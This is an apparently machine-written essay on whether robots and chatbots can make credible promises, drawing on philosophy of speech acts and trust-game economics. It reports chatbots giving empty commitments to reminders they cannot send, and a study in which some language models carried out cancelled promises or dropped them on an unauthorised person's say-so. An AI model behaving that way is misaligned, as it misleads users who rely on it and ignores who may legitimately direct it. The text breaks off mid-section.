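# Trust and commitment in human-robot communication: whether artificial agents can signal trustworthy intent through language

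## What trust, commitment and promising mean when one party is a machine

Researchers who study trust and commitment in human-robot communication examine what happens when a machine tells a person what it is going to do. The machine may be a physical robot, a chatbot, or a software agent that can act on other systems. The person often has to decide whether to depend on the machine before there is any way to check that it will do what it said. Philosophers, economists, psychologists and engineers all study the subject, but they do not always mean the same thing by "trust".

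A user might ask a chatbot for a reminder to pay the rent, get the answer "I'll remind you tomorrow", and stop keeping track. Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Empty Commitments* that a chatbot with no scheduler will not run again until the user next writes to it. The user therefore believes there is a reminder when none exists.

People do let go of a task in this way, at least once a reminder has worked for them before. In *Let it go* (Dupre and Ball, 2026), 320 students memorised word pairs and then watched for certain words during a long, dull sorting task. Some knew that the pairs would appear on the screen to help them. In the first session, this made no measurable difference to how often they thought about the pairs. In the second, students who had been told the reminders were certain to come reported thinking about the pairs in 13 to 16 percent of spot checks, compared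 with 36 to 45 percent for students who had no reminders. When the experimenters then withheld the reminders, students who had counted on them got 15 percent of the targets right, compared with 29 percent for students who had never had any. Dupre and Ball call this last difference only suggestive. The assurance also came from an experimenter's instructions rather than from a machine saying "I will", so the study supports the second half of the rent story (people stop rehearsing what they expect to be reminded of) better than the first.

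The rent reminder raises two questions that need separate evidence: whether the sentence changes what the user does, and whether the reminder will arrive. An experiment in which people hand money to a robot can answer the first question without testing the robot's reliability. A test of whether software sets the alarm it mentions can answer the second, but it need not involve a user, so it can leave the first unanswered.

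### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Relying on something, such as an alarm clock, means acting on the assumption that it will work as expected, with no view of its intentions. A person who trusts also accepts the risk that the other party will let them down, because they expect that party to act well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* credits the philosopher Annette Baier with the usual way of telling the two apart, which is to look at how people react to failure. An alarm clock that breaks only disappoints its owner, while a friend who forgets to wake someone can betray them, or at least let them down.

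Neither attitude requires certainty. Someone can make plans that depend on something happening while doubting that it will. But trust seems to shrink the more a person checks, and a user who asks the assistant for a reminder and also sets a phone alarm has not trusted the assistant with much.

Engineers tend to use the word "trust" more broadly. Lee and See's *Trust in automation* defines it as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or automated, will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Reliance is a behaviour that trust guides but does not fully determine. A pilot may trust the autopilot but have no time to switch it on. The distinction matters for interpreting experiments because they mostly record behaviour. A participant who hands money to a robot may trust it, may be relying on it as one relies on a vending machine,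 or may just think the odds are good.

An agent is trustworthy if it will actually do what someone trusts it to do, regardless of the impression it gives. This requires competence and, in a person, willingness. What could take the place of willingness in a machine is disputed. Trustworthiness also varies by task, so an assistant that cannot keep a reminder may still be good at correcting a letter.

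Trust is calibrated when it rises and falls with the agent's trustworthiness. Overtrust is more trust than that trustworthiness warrants. Lee and See describe the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew let a faulty navigation system carry it off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. They also describe the opposite error, in which paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their potential benefit. Mazzola, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness*, add that nobody can infer a robot's trustworthiness from how much people trust it, because trust also depends on the person, the setting and how the person feels. A design that makes people trust a robot more is therefore an improvement only where they trusted it too little before.

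### Promises and commitments

A promise is a statement by which a speaker takes on an obligation to do something in the future. A forecast such as "It will rain tomorrow" can have the same grammar, but it doesn't oblige anyone to make the predicted event happen.

A commitment is an obligation that arises when one party gives an assurance and the other accepts it. Michael and Salice (2016), in *The Sense of Commitment in Human–Robot Interaction*, borrow an example from the philosopher Margaret Gilbert. Two people have agreed to take a walk together. Each is now obliged to keep to a pace the other can manage, to wait while the other ties a shoelace, and not to veer off into the woods without a word. If one of them does veer off, the other is entitled to complain. Two strangers who happen to be walking side by side have no such obligations to each other, though they might look the same from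 a distance.

Many dealings between people are looser than this, and Michael and Salice distinguish strict commitment from the *sense* of commitment, which is feeling bound, or expecting another to feel bound, whether or not an obligation exists. They imagine two factory workers, Polly and Pam, who smoke together on a balcony every afternoon, though they have never agreed to. One day Polly doesn't appear, and Pam feels that Polly owes her an explanation. The feeling will be stronger if the habit has lasted years rather than weeks, if Pam has stopped bringing a lighter because Polly always has one, or if Pam has to climb five flights of stairs to get there. In each case, one person has a goal, needs the other's contribution to reach it, and has come to expect that contribution.

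The sense of commitment can also be one-sided. Michael and Salice describe a man whose phone dies when he needs it for the address of a party, and who gets angry at it as though it had betrayed him. He would presumably deny that the phone had ever committed to anything. The user with the rent to pay may likewise be sure, on reflection, that software cannot owe anybody a reminder, and still be annoyed when it fails to come. So a machine's "I will" could affect people's behaviour even if no machine can make a commitment in the strict sense. Michael and Salice deliberately leave open whether a machine can make such a commitment.

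### Three kinds of machine

An embodied social robot usually has a voice, and its gaze and movements can also show what it is about to do. A chatbot can communicate only through conversation. A language agent is a language model that can use software tools as well as write text, so it can do some of the things it says it will do.

Findings about one kind of artificial agent do not automatically apply to another. Mazzola and colleagues argue that a robot whose movements make its goal obvious needs fewer words to explain itself, though they warn that a badly designed body can lead people to misread it. A chatbot has no movements to help explain its goal. Whether a system can keep the promise "I'll remind you tomorrow" depends on what it is connected to. A chatbot with no tools makes an empty commitment when it says this, because nothing in the system can carry it out. A language agent with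 a scheduler can keep the promise, provided it also makes the call that sets the reminder.

### The trust game

To measure whether a promise works, researchers need a situation in which believing it is risky and breaking it pays. The standard one in economics is the trust game, in which one player risks money on another, who may repay or keep it. The most relevant version here is from Charness and Dufwenberg (2006), in *Promises and Partnership*. Cominelli, Feri and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and trust in human–robot interaction*, later made a humanoid robot the second player and kept the same payoffs, but in euros instead of dollars.

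Player A moves first and chooses Out or In. Out ends the game. If A goes In, the result depends on whether player B chooses to roll a die.

| A chooses | B chooses | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out | (no effect) | 5 | 5 |
| In | Don't Roll | 0 | 14 |
| In | Roll | 12 with probability 5/6, otherwise 0 | 10 |

Rolling costs B 4 and is worth 10 to A on average (5/6 of 12). An A who cares only about average winnings should therefore go In if B is more likely than not to roll. A purely selfish B never rolls, so an A who foresees this stays Out, and both end with 5 when each could have had 10 on average.

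Before A decides, B may send A a message. The message is cheap talk, meaning it costs nothing to send, binds nobody, and doesn't change the payoffs in the table. If players cared only about money, the message would make no difference.

The die is there to hide what B did. If A receives 12, B must have rolled, but a 0 could mean either that B kept the money or that B rolled a one. If A had thought it 75 percent likely that B would roll, then after a zero there is still one chance in three that B kept the promise and rolled a one. Charness and Dufwenberg wanted this doubt because when people work on another's behalf, a poor result often could reflect either bad luck or a lack of effort. They also had a die rolled for every B, including those who had chosen not to roll, so that nobody in the room could identify the defectors. A user whose reminder never appears is often in A's position, unsure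 whether the assistant did nothing or the phone was on silent.

### What promises did between people

Charness and Dufwenberg ran the game with students in Santa Barbara. Each student played once with an anonymous partner, and those who could send messages wrote them by hand in their own words. Without messages, 56 percent of A's chose In and 44 percent of B's chose Roll. When B's could write to A's, 74 percent of A's chose In and 67 percent of B's chose Roll. The share of pairs that made both choices rose from 20 to 50 percent. Messages from A to B had no significant effect.

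Promises seem to account for most of the effect. Of the 24 A's who received one, 22 went In (92 percent), compared with half of the 18 who did not. Of the 24 B's who made one, 18 rolled (75 percent), compared with 10 of the other 18 (56 percent). The difference among B's is only marginally significant, and some of it may reflect the kind of person who promises, since B's chose whether to make one. But the difference was much larger in a second version of the game, where staying Out paid each player 7. In that version, 83 percent of B's who promised rolled, compared with 16 percent of those who did not.

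People believed promises somewhat more often than their partners kept them. Six of the 22 A's who went In because of a promise had partners who then chose not to roll. One of those partners had written "Choose In and I will Roll You have my word", a sentence that Cominelli and colleagues later had their robot speak. Believing a promise was still the better bet. Partners who made promises rolled 75 percent of the time, so going In was worth $7.50 on average, against a sure $5. Without messages, partners rolled 44 percent of the time, and going In was worth about $4.40.

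Most of them kept their word even though nobody could catch them and breaking it paid $4 more. Charness and Dufwenberg attribute this to guilt aversion, meaning that people dislike falling short of what they think others expect of them. Let τ be B's estimate of the probability that A assigns to Roll, and let γ measure how much guilt bothers B. Not rolling then gives B a payoff of 14 − 10γτ, and B rolls when this is below 10, that is, when γτ exceeds 0.4. A promise raises τ because B expects A to believe it, so B would feel worse about breaking it. The data are consistent with this explanation. In the main version with messages, B's who rolled thought A's expected more of them than B's who did not (73 percent against 45). This does not prove that guilt aversion was the cause, because people who had already decided to roll may have assumed that others expected it, a possibility Charness and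 Dufwenberg concede they cannot rule out. The main rival explanation is a lying cost, a discomfort at acting against one's own words whatever the other person believes.

Either way, the promise affects B through an internal motive that the payoffs leave out. *Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* reports a rerun under stricter anonymity, meant to remove any worry about what an onlooker might think, and the results were statistically indistinguishable from the original ones. A machine in B's role need not have anything that works like guilt, and if it doesn't, something else must explain any promises it keeps.

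The wording matters as well. In Charness and Dufwenberg's follow-up, *Broken Promises* (2008), B's could send only a bare, ready-made promise or nothing, and the players behaved much as they did when no messages were possible. This makes it harder to apply the 2006 result to machines, many of which speak in stock sentences.

Yet a stock promise can sway people even when it carries no information. In *You Have My Word* (Ma, Meng and Shen, 2015), 17 students played 240 rounds of a simpler trust game, supposedly with real partners whose decisions the researchers had already collected. In each round a student could keep 2 yuan or invest it, in which case the partner received 10 and gave back either 5 or nothing. Some partners first sent the message "I promise to give back half of the money." The researchers had fixed the outcomes so that half of the partners repaid, whether or not they had promised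 to. Students invested in 76 percent of the rounds with a promise and 61 percent of those without, and they mistakenly rated repayment as more likely after a promise. The mistake did not cost them money, because at even odds an investment returned 2.50 yuan on average, more than the 2 they could have kept.

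## Arguments about whether a machine can commit itself

Whether a machine's "I will" can be a promise depends on what a promise requires. *What is a Speech Act?* (Searle, 1965) gives the account that writers on machine promises usually start from. On this account, promising is like scoring a touchdown, because it exists only where there are rules for it. A rule makes certain words count as taking on an obligation, just as a rule makes a touchdown count as six points. Searle set out nine conditions for a sincere promise, and a machine comes much closer to meeting some of them than others.

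### Searle's conditions

The conditions on content are easy to meet. The sentence must describe a future act by the speaker. The hearer must want the act done, and the speaker must believe this, since otherwise the sentence is closer to a threat. It must also not be obvious that the speaker would do it anyway. Searle's example is a happily married man who promises not to desert his wife in the next week, which will probably make her anxious. When a user asks for a reminder, the reply "I'll remind you tomorrow" meets these conditions if registering the request counts as believing that the user wants one.

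Searle does not make ability a separate condition of promising, because anyone who intends to do something already believes they can. But that belief can be wrong. In *Foundations of Illocutionary Logic*, Searle and Vanderveken (1985) add that a speaker who promises to do something presupposes being able to do it, and that this kind of presupposition is about the facts and need not be about anyone's state of mind. A chatbot with no scheduler lacks the ability its promise presupposes, which is why Tang and colleagues call the promise empty.

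There may still have been a promise, even without a scheduler to send the reminder. Searle and Vanderveken allow that a promise can succeed and still be defective when something it presupposes is false. Someone who promises a friend a lift to the airport, forgetting that the car is at the garage, has still promised, and probably owes the friend a taxi. Similarly, the user will not get a reminder, but someone may still owe the user one.

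A sincere speaker must also intend to do the act. Searle relaxes this condition because insincere promises are still promises. The speaker then only has to take responsibility for having the intention, which is why it sounds absurd to say "I promise to do it but I do not intend to". Liberman (2020) similarly argues that people who publicly express a resolve take on the commitments that go with it, whether or not they have the resolve. A machine would then not need the intention, but it would need to be able to take responsibility, which may be harder.

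Searle's essential condition for a promise is that the speaker intends the words to create an obligation. Mr Pickwick, in Dickens's novel, did not promise to marry his landlady, whatever she thought, because he had no such intention. Searle also requires the speaker to intend that the hearer recognise all this from the ordinary meaning of the words. Users understand "I'll remind you" perfectly well, so the doubt is about whether a machine can have the intentions required of the speaker. Searle's background requirement that both parties be conscious of what they are doing could be used to rule machines out at once, but he lists it with deafness, duress and acting in a play, and doesn't seem to have had machines in mind.

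### "But robots can't commit!"

Michael and Salice consider an objection that applies even to a machine with something like intentions. A commitment is supposed to keep someone to a plan when a more tempting option turns up. Suppose a delivery robot has said it will wait at a door, and a more valuable job comes in. If its program ranks the new job higher, the robot leaves, and what it said has made no difference. If engineers programmed it to do whatever it has said it will do, the robot stays, but this seems to be because of the program and not the commitment.

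The point about the robot that stays is weaker than it looks. A robot with the rule "do what you have said you will do" waits at the door because it said it would, and it would have left if it had said nothing. Its earlier statement therefore explains what it does, which is a large part of what people mean by acting on a commitment. Parents train children to keep their word too, and nobody concludes that those children, as adults, are only carrying out their upbringing. If something is still missing, it is that the robot doesn't see the obligation as a reason, which is Searle's essential condition again. A language model's habits come mostly from training, so it may have no identifiable rule of this kind, and people have to test whether its earlier words affect what it does.

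Michael and Salice sidestep the objection rather than try to refute it, because they say it leads to questions such as whether humans have free will. They hypothesize that people who deny that a robot can commit itself may still sense that it has. As an analogy, they describe a man, Sam, who picks up a ball while tidying the living room. His dog bounds over, ready to play fetch. Sam had no plan to play and would deny having agreed to anything, but he may now feel that he ought to throw the ball. Roboticists can therefore aim to build robots that people interact with *as though* commitments were in force. This sense of commitment can take four forms, depending on who is bound to whom and on whether the person or the robot registers it.

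| | Robot bound to person | Person bound to robot |
|---|---|---|
| On the person's side | The person expects the robot to do its part, and takes risks because of that, for instance in a rescue | The person feels bound to do something the robot expects, such as taking their medication |
| On the robot's side | The robot acts partly because it registers that the person expects it to | The robot expects the person to act, and can prompt them |

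Engineers could build the robot's side of the first column, for instance from Charness and Dufwenberg's model of guilt. A programmer could fix the robot's sensitivity to guilt (γ) and have it estimate how strongly A expects it to roll (τ). The more A was counting on the robot, the more likely it would be to roll. Michael and Salice would accept this, since they require only states that motivate the robot as guilt would, whether or not it feels anything. But the programmer could set γ to zero in the next update, and A would have no way of knowing.

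The pragmatic answer leaves the strict question open. Eye contact or a good reputation might lead people to expect a robot's help even though nothing in its program responds to that expectation. They would then wrongly feel that the robot was bound to them. Michael and Salice suggest that a robot that does register expectations would give people better evidence for relying on it. A designer who wanted calibrated trust would build that robot, but one who wanted only trust could leave out the ability to register expectations.

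### A guide robot with obligations

Fernandez Castro, Clodic and colleagues (2019), in *Commitments in Human-Robot Interaction*, combine two philosophical approaches to what commitments do. On the functional approach, commitments reduce uncertainty. Two people about to act together may not know whether the other really wants to, or whether they agree on how to do it. Even if they agree, they may not know it. An assurance removes some of this uncertainty and lets each person plan around what the other will do.

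On the normative approach, commitments create obligations that the other party is entitled to insist on. Fernandez Castro and colleagues distinguish descriptive expectations from normative ones. If a friend who always orders a beer orders water, the failed expectation is descriptive, and one is only surprised. If the friend stays seated on the subway while an older person stands, the failed expectation is normative, and one may feel entitled to say something. The researchers think a robot should be able to handle both kinds.

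Their example is Rackham, a robot that guided visitors at the Space City museum between 2002 and 2005. Rackham's software recorded that the robot and the visitor had agreed to the tour, but made little use of the record once they had set off. The team proposed, but had not yet built, a version that also expects the visitor to follow and the robot to adapt its speed throughout the walk. Rackham would say "please follow me", check that the visitor was coming, and move back and forth a little to show that it was still committed to the task. If the visitor dropped behind, it would stop, look back and wait, then go over and ask whether everything was all right. If the visitor called "Wait for me!", it would apologise and slow down.

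A program can produce all of this behaviour, and museum visitors would probably be better off for it, but whether Rackham would then *owe* anyone a slower pace is a separate question. Rackham may not even be able to apologise. *Chatbot apologies* (2025) argues that a chatbot able to make assertions might still lack the agency and social standing to apologise. It also questions whether a chatbot could have genuinely first-person beliefs, such as the belief that *I* did this. Promising seems to require such beliefs too, since the speaker has to identify a future act as their own.

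### Commitment as a public record

Computer scientists who design systems of many software agents have a way of avoiding these questions. Their early work treated a commitment as an agent's persistence in its own intentions. Later work, including that of Munindar Singh and of Nicoletta Fornara and Marco Colombetti, treated it as a relation between agents, much like a debt. Following them, Tang and colleagues write a commitment as

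c = ⟨x, y, φ, α, ρ, δ⟩

This means that a debtor x owes a creditor y the action α once the condition φ holds, within the time window δ, unless ρ releases the debtor. In the rent example, x is the assistant, y is the user, α is sending the reminder, φ is the arrival of tomorrow morning, δ might run until the rent is due, and ρ would be the user writing "never mind".

The definition does not refer to beliefs or intentions, so someone with the conversation log and a record of the software's actions could work out whether a commitment exists, whether it has come due, and whether the debtor has met it.

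The definition also specifies who may cancel a commitment. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives that power to the creditor, anyone the creditor has named to decide, and anyone the operator's policy authorises. Rank alone is not enough, so if an assistant has told Alice that it will book a room, her manager cannot cancel the booking by default, but a colleague she has put in charge of it can.

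When Wei and colleagues tested six language models in a simulated workplace chat, several mishandled attempts to cancel a promise, in opposite ways. With no policy in place, a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, carried out the promised act in 69 percent of runs after the person it was owed to had directly cancelled it. The larger Qwen3.8-27B never did that, but it dropped the promise in 89 percent of runs when a colleague with no authority to cancel it told it to. Keeping a written ledger of commitments stopped four of the five models that tried it from carrying out cancelled promises. So part of respecting an obligation is keeping track of it, which a machine can do whatever its inner life is like.

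Promise Theory, a framework that came out of software for managing data centres, requires even less. Burgess (2026), in *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents*, defines a promise as an intention that one agent shares with another, and says that this takes neither intelligence nor free will. Door handles and the receptors on cells make promises in this sense. A machine can too, but this definition leaves out the obligation that made the question interesting. Burgess accepts this, holding that whoever chooses to use a service takes on the risk that it will fail, and that there is no use in blaming a chatbot for a bad answer.

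### What a machine has to lose

The debtor-creditor definition doesn't cover what happens when a debtor defaults. Schlangen (2025) holds that something is a commitment only if breaking it can have consequences, which range from mild annoyance to the loss of freedom. A user can be annoyed with a chatbot, but it is harder to say whether the chatbot must care about that annoyance for it to count as a consequence.

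Butlin and Viebahn (2025) argue in *AI assertion* that something close to this is required. Like most recent philosophers of language models, they write about asserting rather than promising, but the argument carries over. They say that to assert something, an entity must produce outputs whose function is to describe, and the agents it interacts with must be able to sanction it. A language model that has had only its initial training on text fails the first requirement. A model that developers have further trained for correctness may meet it, but still fails the second. People can rate its answers poorly and stop believing it, but losing credibility is not bad for a system with no interests.

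One might reply that developers do retrain models that users complain about, and that retraining changes behaviour as a sanction is meant to. If sanctions exist to keep speakers honest, retraining may be enough, and may work better than embarrassment does with people. But a sanction also lets the wronged person hold the speaker to account, and adjusting the model months later does not give the user who missed the rent a way to do that. This second purpose matters more for a promise than for an assertion, because a promise is owed to a particular person.

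Tiehen's *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts* would rule out machine promises at an earlier step, by denying that language models can perform speech acts at all. It argues that language models cannot learn or understand causal relations, that understanding other minds requires a causal theory of them, and that speech acts require understanding other minds. The argument depends most on the first premise, which seems doubtful given that language models can find the line of code that made a program crash. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, find strong considerations for and against the view that chatbots make assertions, and propose an intermediate category of "proto-assertors". A user could presumably take a proto-promise into account but could not demand that the chatbot keep it. This describes much of what chatbots now say, but it leaves open what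 a user should do when a chatbot fails to send a promised reminder.

### Can anyone trust a machine, or only rely on it?

The same disagreement comes up in the philosophy of trust. By Annette Baier's test, people can trust a machine only if it can betray them, not just disappoint them. People sometimes react as though a machine had betrayed them, like the man who got angry with his phone. Philosophers disagree about whether such a reaction could ever be *fitting*, as it can be with a friend who forgets.

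Several writers think a machine cannot commit itself. In 2013, Philip Nickel called it absurd to hold a computer system accountable for a promise. Almotahari (2025) makes a related argument in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, concluding that language models cannot be cooperative speakers. On this account, cooperative speakers care about getting things right for the people they talk to, which is a kind of respect, and people owe respect in return to those who show it. But people do not owe language models this respect. Because the argument draws a conclusion about the machine from what people owe it, it will not persuade anyone who already suspects that people might owe some machines something.

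On the other side, Löhr's *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* starts from the fact that promises are owed to particular people. If someone promises to mow a neighbour's lawn and doesn't, the neighbour has a complaint against that person. A user let down by a chatbot also looks for someone to complain to. Löhr argues that resenting the engineers makes no sense, because they did not control what the chatbot said, and that the company is often no better a target. With only the chatbot left, people must either widen their idea of responsibility to include it or accept that chatbots do not really speak, which leaves no words for what chatbots do. Löhr prefers to widen the idea. But the lack of a better target does not show that the chatbot is a good one, since some harms, such as hail ruining a farmer's crop, leave nobody to resent.

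Whichever side is right, people can trust a machine, because they can be mistaken in expecting another party to act well. The dispute is over whether trust in a machine is always mistaken in this way. In practice, this matters most in situations that nobody foresaw. Someone who relies on a reminder service can judge it by its record. Someone who trusts a friend to remind them also expects the friend to notice that the bank is closing early and call sooner. Users can find out whether a machine does this too. If it did so dependably, the claim that people are justified only in relying on it, not in trusting it, would amount to a claim about whom to blame.

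### The machine as a proxy

Many philosophers who deny that a machine can bind itself hold the proxy view, on which the company or person behind a chatbot makes the promise through it. This view is consistent with a rule that Searle, Fornara and Colombetti, and Burgess all accept, that nobody can promise what another agent will do. When a chatbot tells a customer "a colleague will call you back", the company binds itself through a machine it has authorised to speak, much as it might through a printed order form. The chatbot does not have to put an obligation on the colleague, which it could not do on its own authority.

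Löhr accepts this for simple dealings. If a customer orders chocolate through Amazon's assistant Alexa and receives socks, Amazon owes the apology. But Löhr thinks the view fails for assistants that go on learning after the sale. Löhr imagines an "Alexa 2.0" sold with a warning in its manual that it needs about a year to adapt to its owner. The owner tells it to turn the oven on at six and comes home to cold food. On another occasion, it promises to buy a new Amazon product as soon as it comes out, and then doesn't. Amazon's technicians find nothing wrong, because the device is still learning. Nobody at Amazon controlled the failure or could have predicted it. Löhr uses the term "speech act responsibility gap" for cases like this, where a promise to the owner has been broken, but not by the company.

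The example of the new product is not very convincing. If Amazon owes the customer chocolate when Alexa takes an order for today, it is hard to see why it should owe nothing when Alexa takes an order for next month. Lack of control also does not generally release a company from its obligations. A firm may have to honour a sales assistant's promise even if no manager knew of it, because the firm chose to have that person serve customers. The warning in the manual is also the company's own, and a seller cannot usually decide the extent of its liability by itself. Judges seem unsympathetic to this argument too. According to DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026), a German court has rejected the defence that a company's chatbot is a third party.

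Löhr's argument is more convincing for small personal assurances. When an assistant gets the time of a film wrong and says "I promise to be more careful about the time in the future", it is a stretch to say that Amazon has promised this user to be more careful, because nobody at Amazon formed that intention. Amazon might still have to compensate the user for a loss, but people can owe compensation for harm without having promised anything. The proxy view therefore works best where a company has put a machine in charge of transactions such as orders, bookings and refunds, and worst where the machine is mainly there for companionship.

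Individuals use machines as proxies too. In *Large Language Models in Large Language Games*, Cousens asks whether an emailed promise still counts as a promise, now that a language model may have written it. It seems to count if a person has read the draft and pressed send, since the sender has adopted the words. Tang and colleagues likewise do not count an email that an agent drafts for its user as the agent's own commitment. The case is harder when software answers its owner's mail unsupervised, because the owner may not know what they have promised until someone asks them to do it.

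When a company makes a promise through a machine, its reasons for keeping the promise matter more than anything inside the machine. For example, a chatbot may promise reminders but have no scheduler to send them. The company has a reason to install one if it loses a customer every time a reminder fails, but if it loses nothing, it can leave the chatbot as it is.

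## When a machine's words carry information: the game theory

If a company loses nothing when its chatbot breaks a promise, customers have little reason to believe the promise. We can use game theory to calculate how much the company would have to lose, and how often such promises must be kept, before a customer should act on one. In the trust game as used here, B is a machine and its operator together, so B's payoffs are the operator's.

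### What free words can convey

Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, argue that cheap talk can be believable even though sending a message has no direct effect on the speaker's payoff. Listeners act on what they hear, and a misinformed listener may do something that is bad for the speaker too. In their example, a firm called Rayco has a demanding job and an undemanding one to fill, and only the applicant, Sally, knows how able she is. If Sally would be bored in a job below her ability and overwhelmed in one above it, she has no reason to lie, and Rayco can simply ask her. But if the demanding job pays better and Rayco can't easily monitor her work, Sally will want that job whatever her ability. She will then say she is able whether or not it is true, so Rayco learns nothing from her answer.

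Even when Sally has no reason to lie, there is an equilibrium (a situation where neither side gains by changing its strategy alone) in which Rayco ignores her and she has no reason to say anything informative. Every cheap-talk game has such a "babbling" equilibrium. Farrell and Rabin think it is absurd to predict that people who share a language will behave this way. Such people start from the usual meaning of the words, then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it.

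Often the speaker wants to exaggerate, but only up to a point. Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that such a speaker can still indicate which of several ranges the truth lies in. Suppose an assistant's success rate at some task is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The user wants to rely on it to exactly that degree, and the operator would like the user to rely on it by 0.1 more. Exact reports would not be credible, because the operator would inflate every one of them, but a choice between two crude reports, "poor" and "good", can be. If both sides' losses grow with the square of the error, a formula in Wolitzky's (2024) *Lecture 4*, from a graduate course at MIT, puts the dividing line between the two at 0.3. Users who hear "poor" then assume a success rate of 0.15, and those who hear "good" assume 0.65. An operator whose assistant has a success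 rate of 0.2 would like users to assume 0.3, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so it reports "poor". If the operator wanted to exaggerate by 0.25 or more, even these two reports would not be credible.

A promise is about what the speaker will do, so the listener also has to ask whether the speaker would have a reason to do it if believed. Farrell and Rabin imagine two friends, Susan and Roberto, who want to eat together and must choose among several restaurants. Susan's "I'm off to Eatery 2" is *self-signalling*, because she wants Roberto to believe it only if it is true. It is also *self-committing*, because if he believes it, she has a reason to go there.

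A promise to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma has neither property. In Farrell and Rabin's version, two business partners, Susan and Roberto, get 7 each if both work hard and 6 each if neither does. If only one works hard, the one who slacks gets 8 and the other gets 5. Whatever she plans to do, Susan wants Roberto to believe that she will work hard, and if he believes her, she still does better by slacking.

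B's promise to roll fails in the same way. B wants A to go In whether or not it plans to roll, because it gets 10 if it rolls and 14 if it doesn't, compared with 5 if A stays Out. Once A is In, B does better by not rolling. Wolitzky includes games where the speaker always wants the listener to make the same choice among those in which cheap talk conveys nothing, as well as games where one side's gain is the other's loss. The trust game is not one of pure conflict, since both players prefer a kept promise to no deal, but this shared interest does not make the promise any more credible.

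A speaker who only wants one thing can still give useful information about something else. In another of Wolitzky's examples, a seller who cares only about making a sale can credibly tell a buyer which of two products suits the buyer better, which raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. By the same reasoning, a user might believe an assistant about which of two tasks it does better while disregarding its promise to do either.

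Farrell and Rabin concede that people lie less, and doubt each other less, than the theory predicts. The experiments with human promises support this. But people who extend their habit of trust to a machine may be misled, because its operator could be much closer to the ruthless player in the theory.

### Costly signals and commitment devices

When listeners have no reason to believe a speaker's words, the speaker may have to do something difficult or expensive instead. The economist Michael Spence, who developed the theory of costly signals in the 1970s, used education as an example. If studying is harder for less able workers, some of them will decide that a degree is not worth the trouble. An employer can then learn something about a worker's ability from the degree, even if the course taught nothing useful.

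Charging B a fee to make a promise would instead deter trustworthy machines before untrustworthy ones. Suppose A goes In only after a promise. A machine that is going to roll gains 5 from being believed (10 instead of 5), so its operator would pay up to 5 for the chance to promise. A machine that is not going to roll gains 9, so its operator would pay up to 9. An expensive body or a pleasant voice has the same weakness as a signal, because it costs the same whether or not the machine keeps its word.

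A guarantee works better. Suppose B offers to pay A 12 whenever A ends up with nothing. A machine that rolls pays only one time in six, which leaves its operator with 8 on average, still more than 5. A machine that doesn't roll pays every time, which leaves its operator with 2, so the operator would rather not make the offer. Any guarantee between 9 and 30 separates the two kinds of machine, and A never has to find out whether B rolled.

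A commitment device changes what B will do, whereas a signal only reveals what B was going to do anyway. Thomas Schelling made the idea central to *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), where he pointed out that people can gain by giving up options. A general who burns the bridge behind the army can no longer retreat, and the enemy knows it. In the trust game, B could hand 5 to a referee who returns it only if B rolls. B would then get 10 from rolling and 9 from not rolling. An assistant that sets an alarm on the user's own phone does something similar, because the reminder will arrive even if the assistant never runs again.

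### How far a promise should change A's mind

A should go In only if B is more likely than not to roll. Whether B rolls depends on its lying cost, c, which Cominelli and colleagues subtract from the 14 that B gets for breaking its promise. If c is below 4, B still does better by breaking its promise. If c is above 4, B rolls, and A goes In if it knows this. Cominelli and colleagues suggest that people guess c from how human B seems, since a dislike of lying is a human trait. This may explain why someone believes a robot, but seeming human does not give the robot a lying cost.

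Usually A cannot observe c and has to go by what machines of this sort tend to do. Suppose 30 percent of them are trustworthy, meaning that they always promise to roll and always do. The other 70 percent never roll, but they make the same promise with probability s. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that a machine that has promised is trustworthy:

P(trustworthy | promise) = 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7s)

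| s | A's belief after a promise | A's average from going In | A's better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 3.00 | Out |
| 0.4 | 0.52 | 5.17 | In |
| 0 | 1.00 | 10.00 | In |

When s = 1, every machine makes the promise, so hearing it doesn't change A's belief. When s = 0.4, out of 100 machines, all 30 trustworthy ones promise and so do 28 of the 70 untrustworthy ones. Just over half of the promises then come from trustworthy machines, which is barely enough for A to trust a machine that promises. If s rises above 3/7, or about 0.43, a promise is no longer enough.

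The harm comes when A believes a promise that carries no information. Suppose every machine promises, but a machine keeps its word three times in ten. If a friendly voice persuades A to go In, A can expect 3 instead of the 5 available by not going In. This can happen even if the machine says nothing unusual.

It isn't obvious why s would ever be below 1 when promises are free. An untrustworthy machine gets 5 if it says nothing and A stays Out, and 14 if it promises and A believes it. The effect of a lying cost depends on why the machine would not roll. If it could roll but prefers not to, a lying cost above 4 is enough to make it keep its promise. If it cannot roll at all, like a chatbot with no scheduler, a lying cost can only stop it from promising, and must exceed 9 to do so. A lying cost of 6 would therefore make the capable machines reliable, but the incapable ones would still make empty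 promises.

Asking for a promise can also push s towards 1. Ismayilov and Potters (2017), in *Elicited vs. voluntary promises*, let the player in A's position request a promise. Most did, and nearly all of their partners then gave one. Players were more likely to trust these promises than voluntary ones, but partners were no more likely to act trustworthily after making them. A user who asks an assistant "Are you sure you'll remember?" may likewise be reassured by the answer without learning anything about whether it will.

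A low s also doesn't guarantee that users benefit. Wolitzky contrasts cheap talk with models in which the speaker can commit in advance to a rule for what to say. Suppose one company ran all 100 machines and could publicly fix s. To get as many people as possible to go In, it would set s just below 3/7, where acting on a promise is barely worthwhile. Users would be right to believe the promises but would gain almost nothing from doing so.

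### Where a machine's lying cost could come from

*Promises and expectations* (Ederer and Stremitzer, 2017) lists three reasons people keep promises: a third party enforces them, breaking them would hurt future dealings, and they have moral force. Each reason has a rough counterpart for machines. Unlike a person, software can also be opened for the other side to read.

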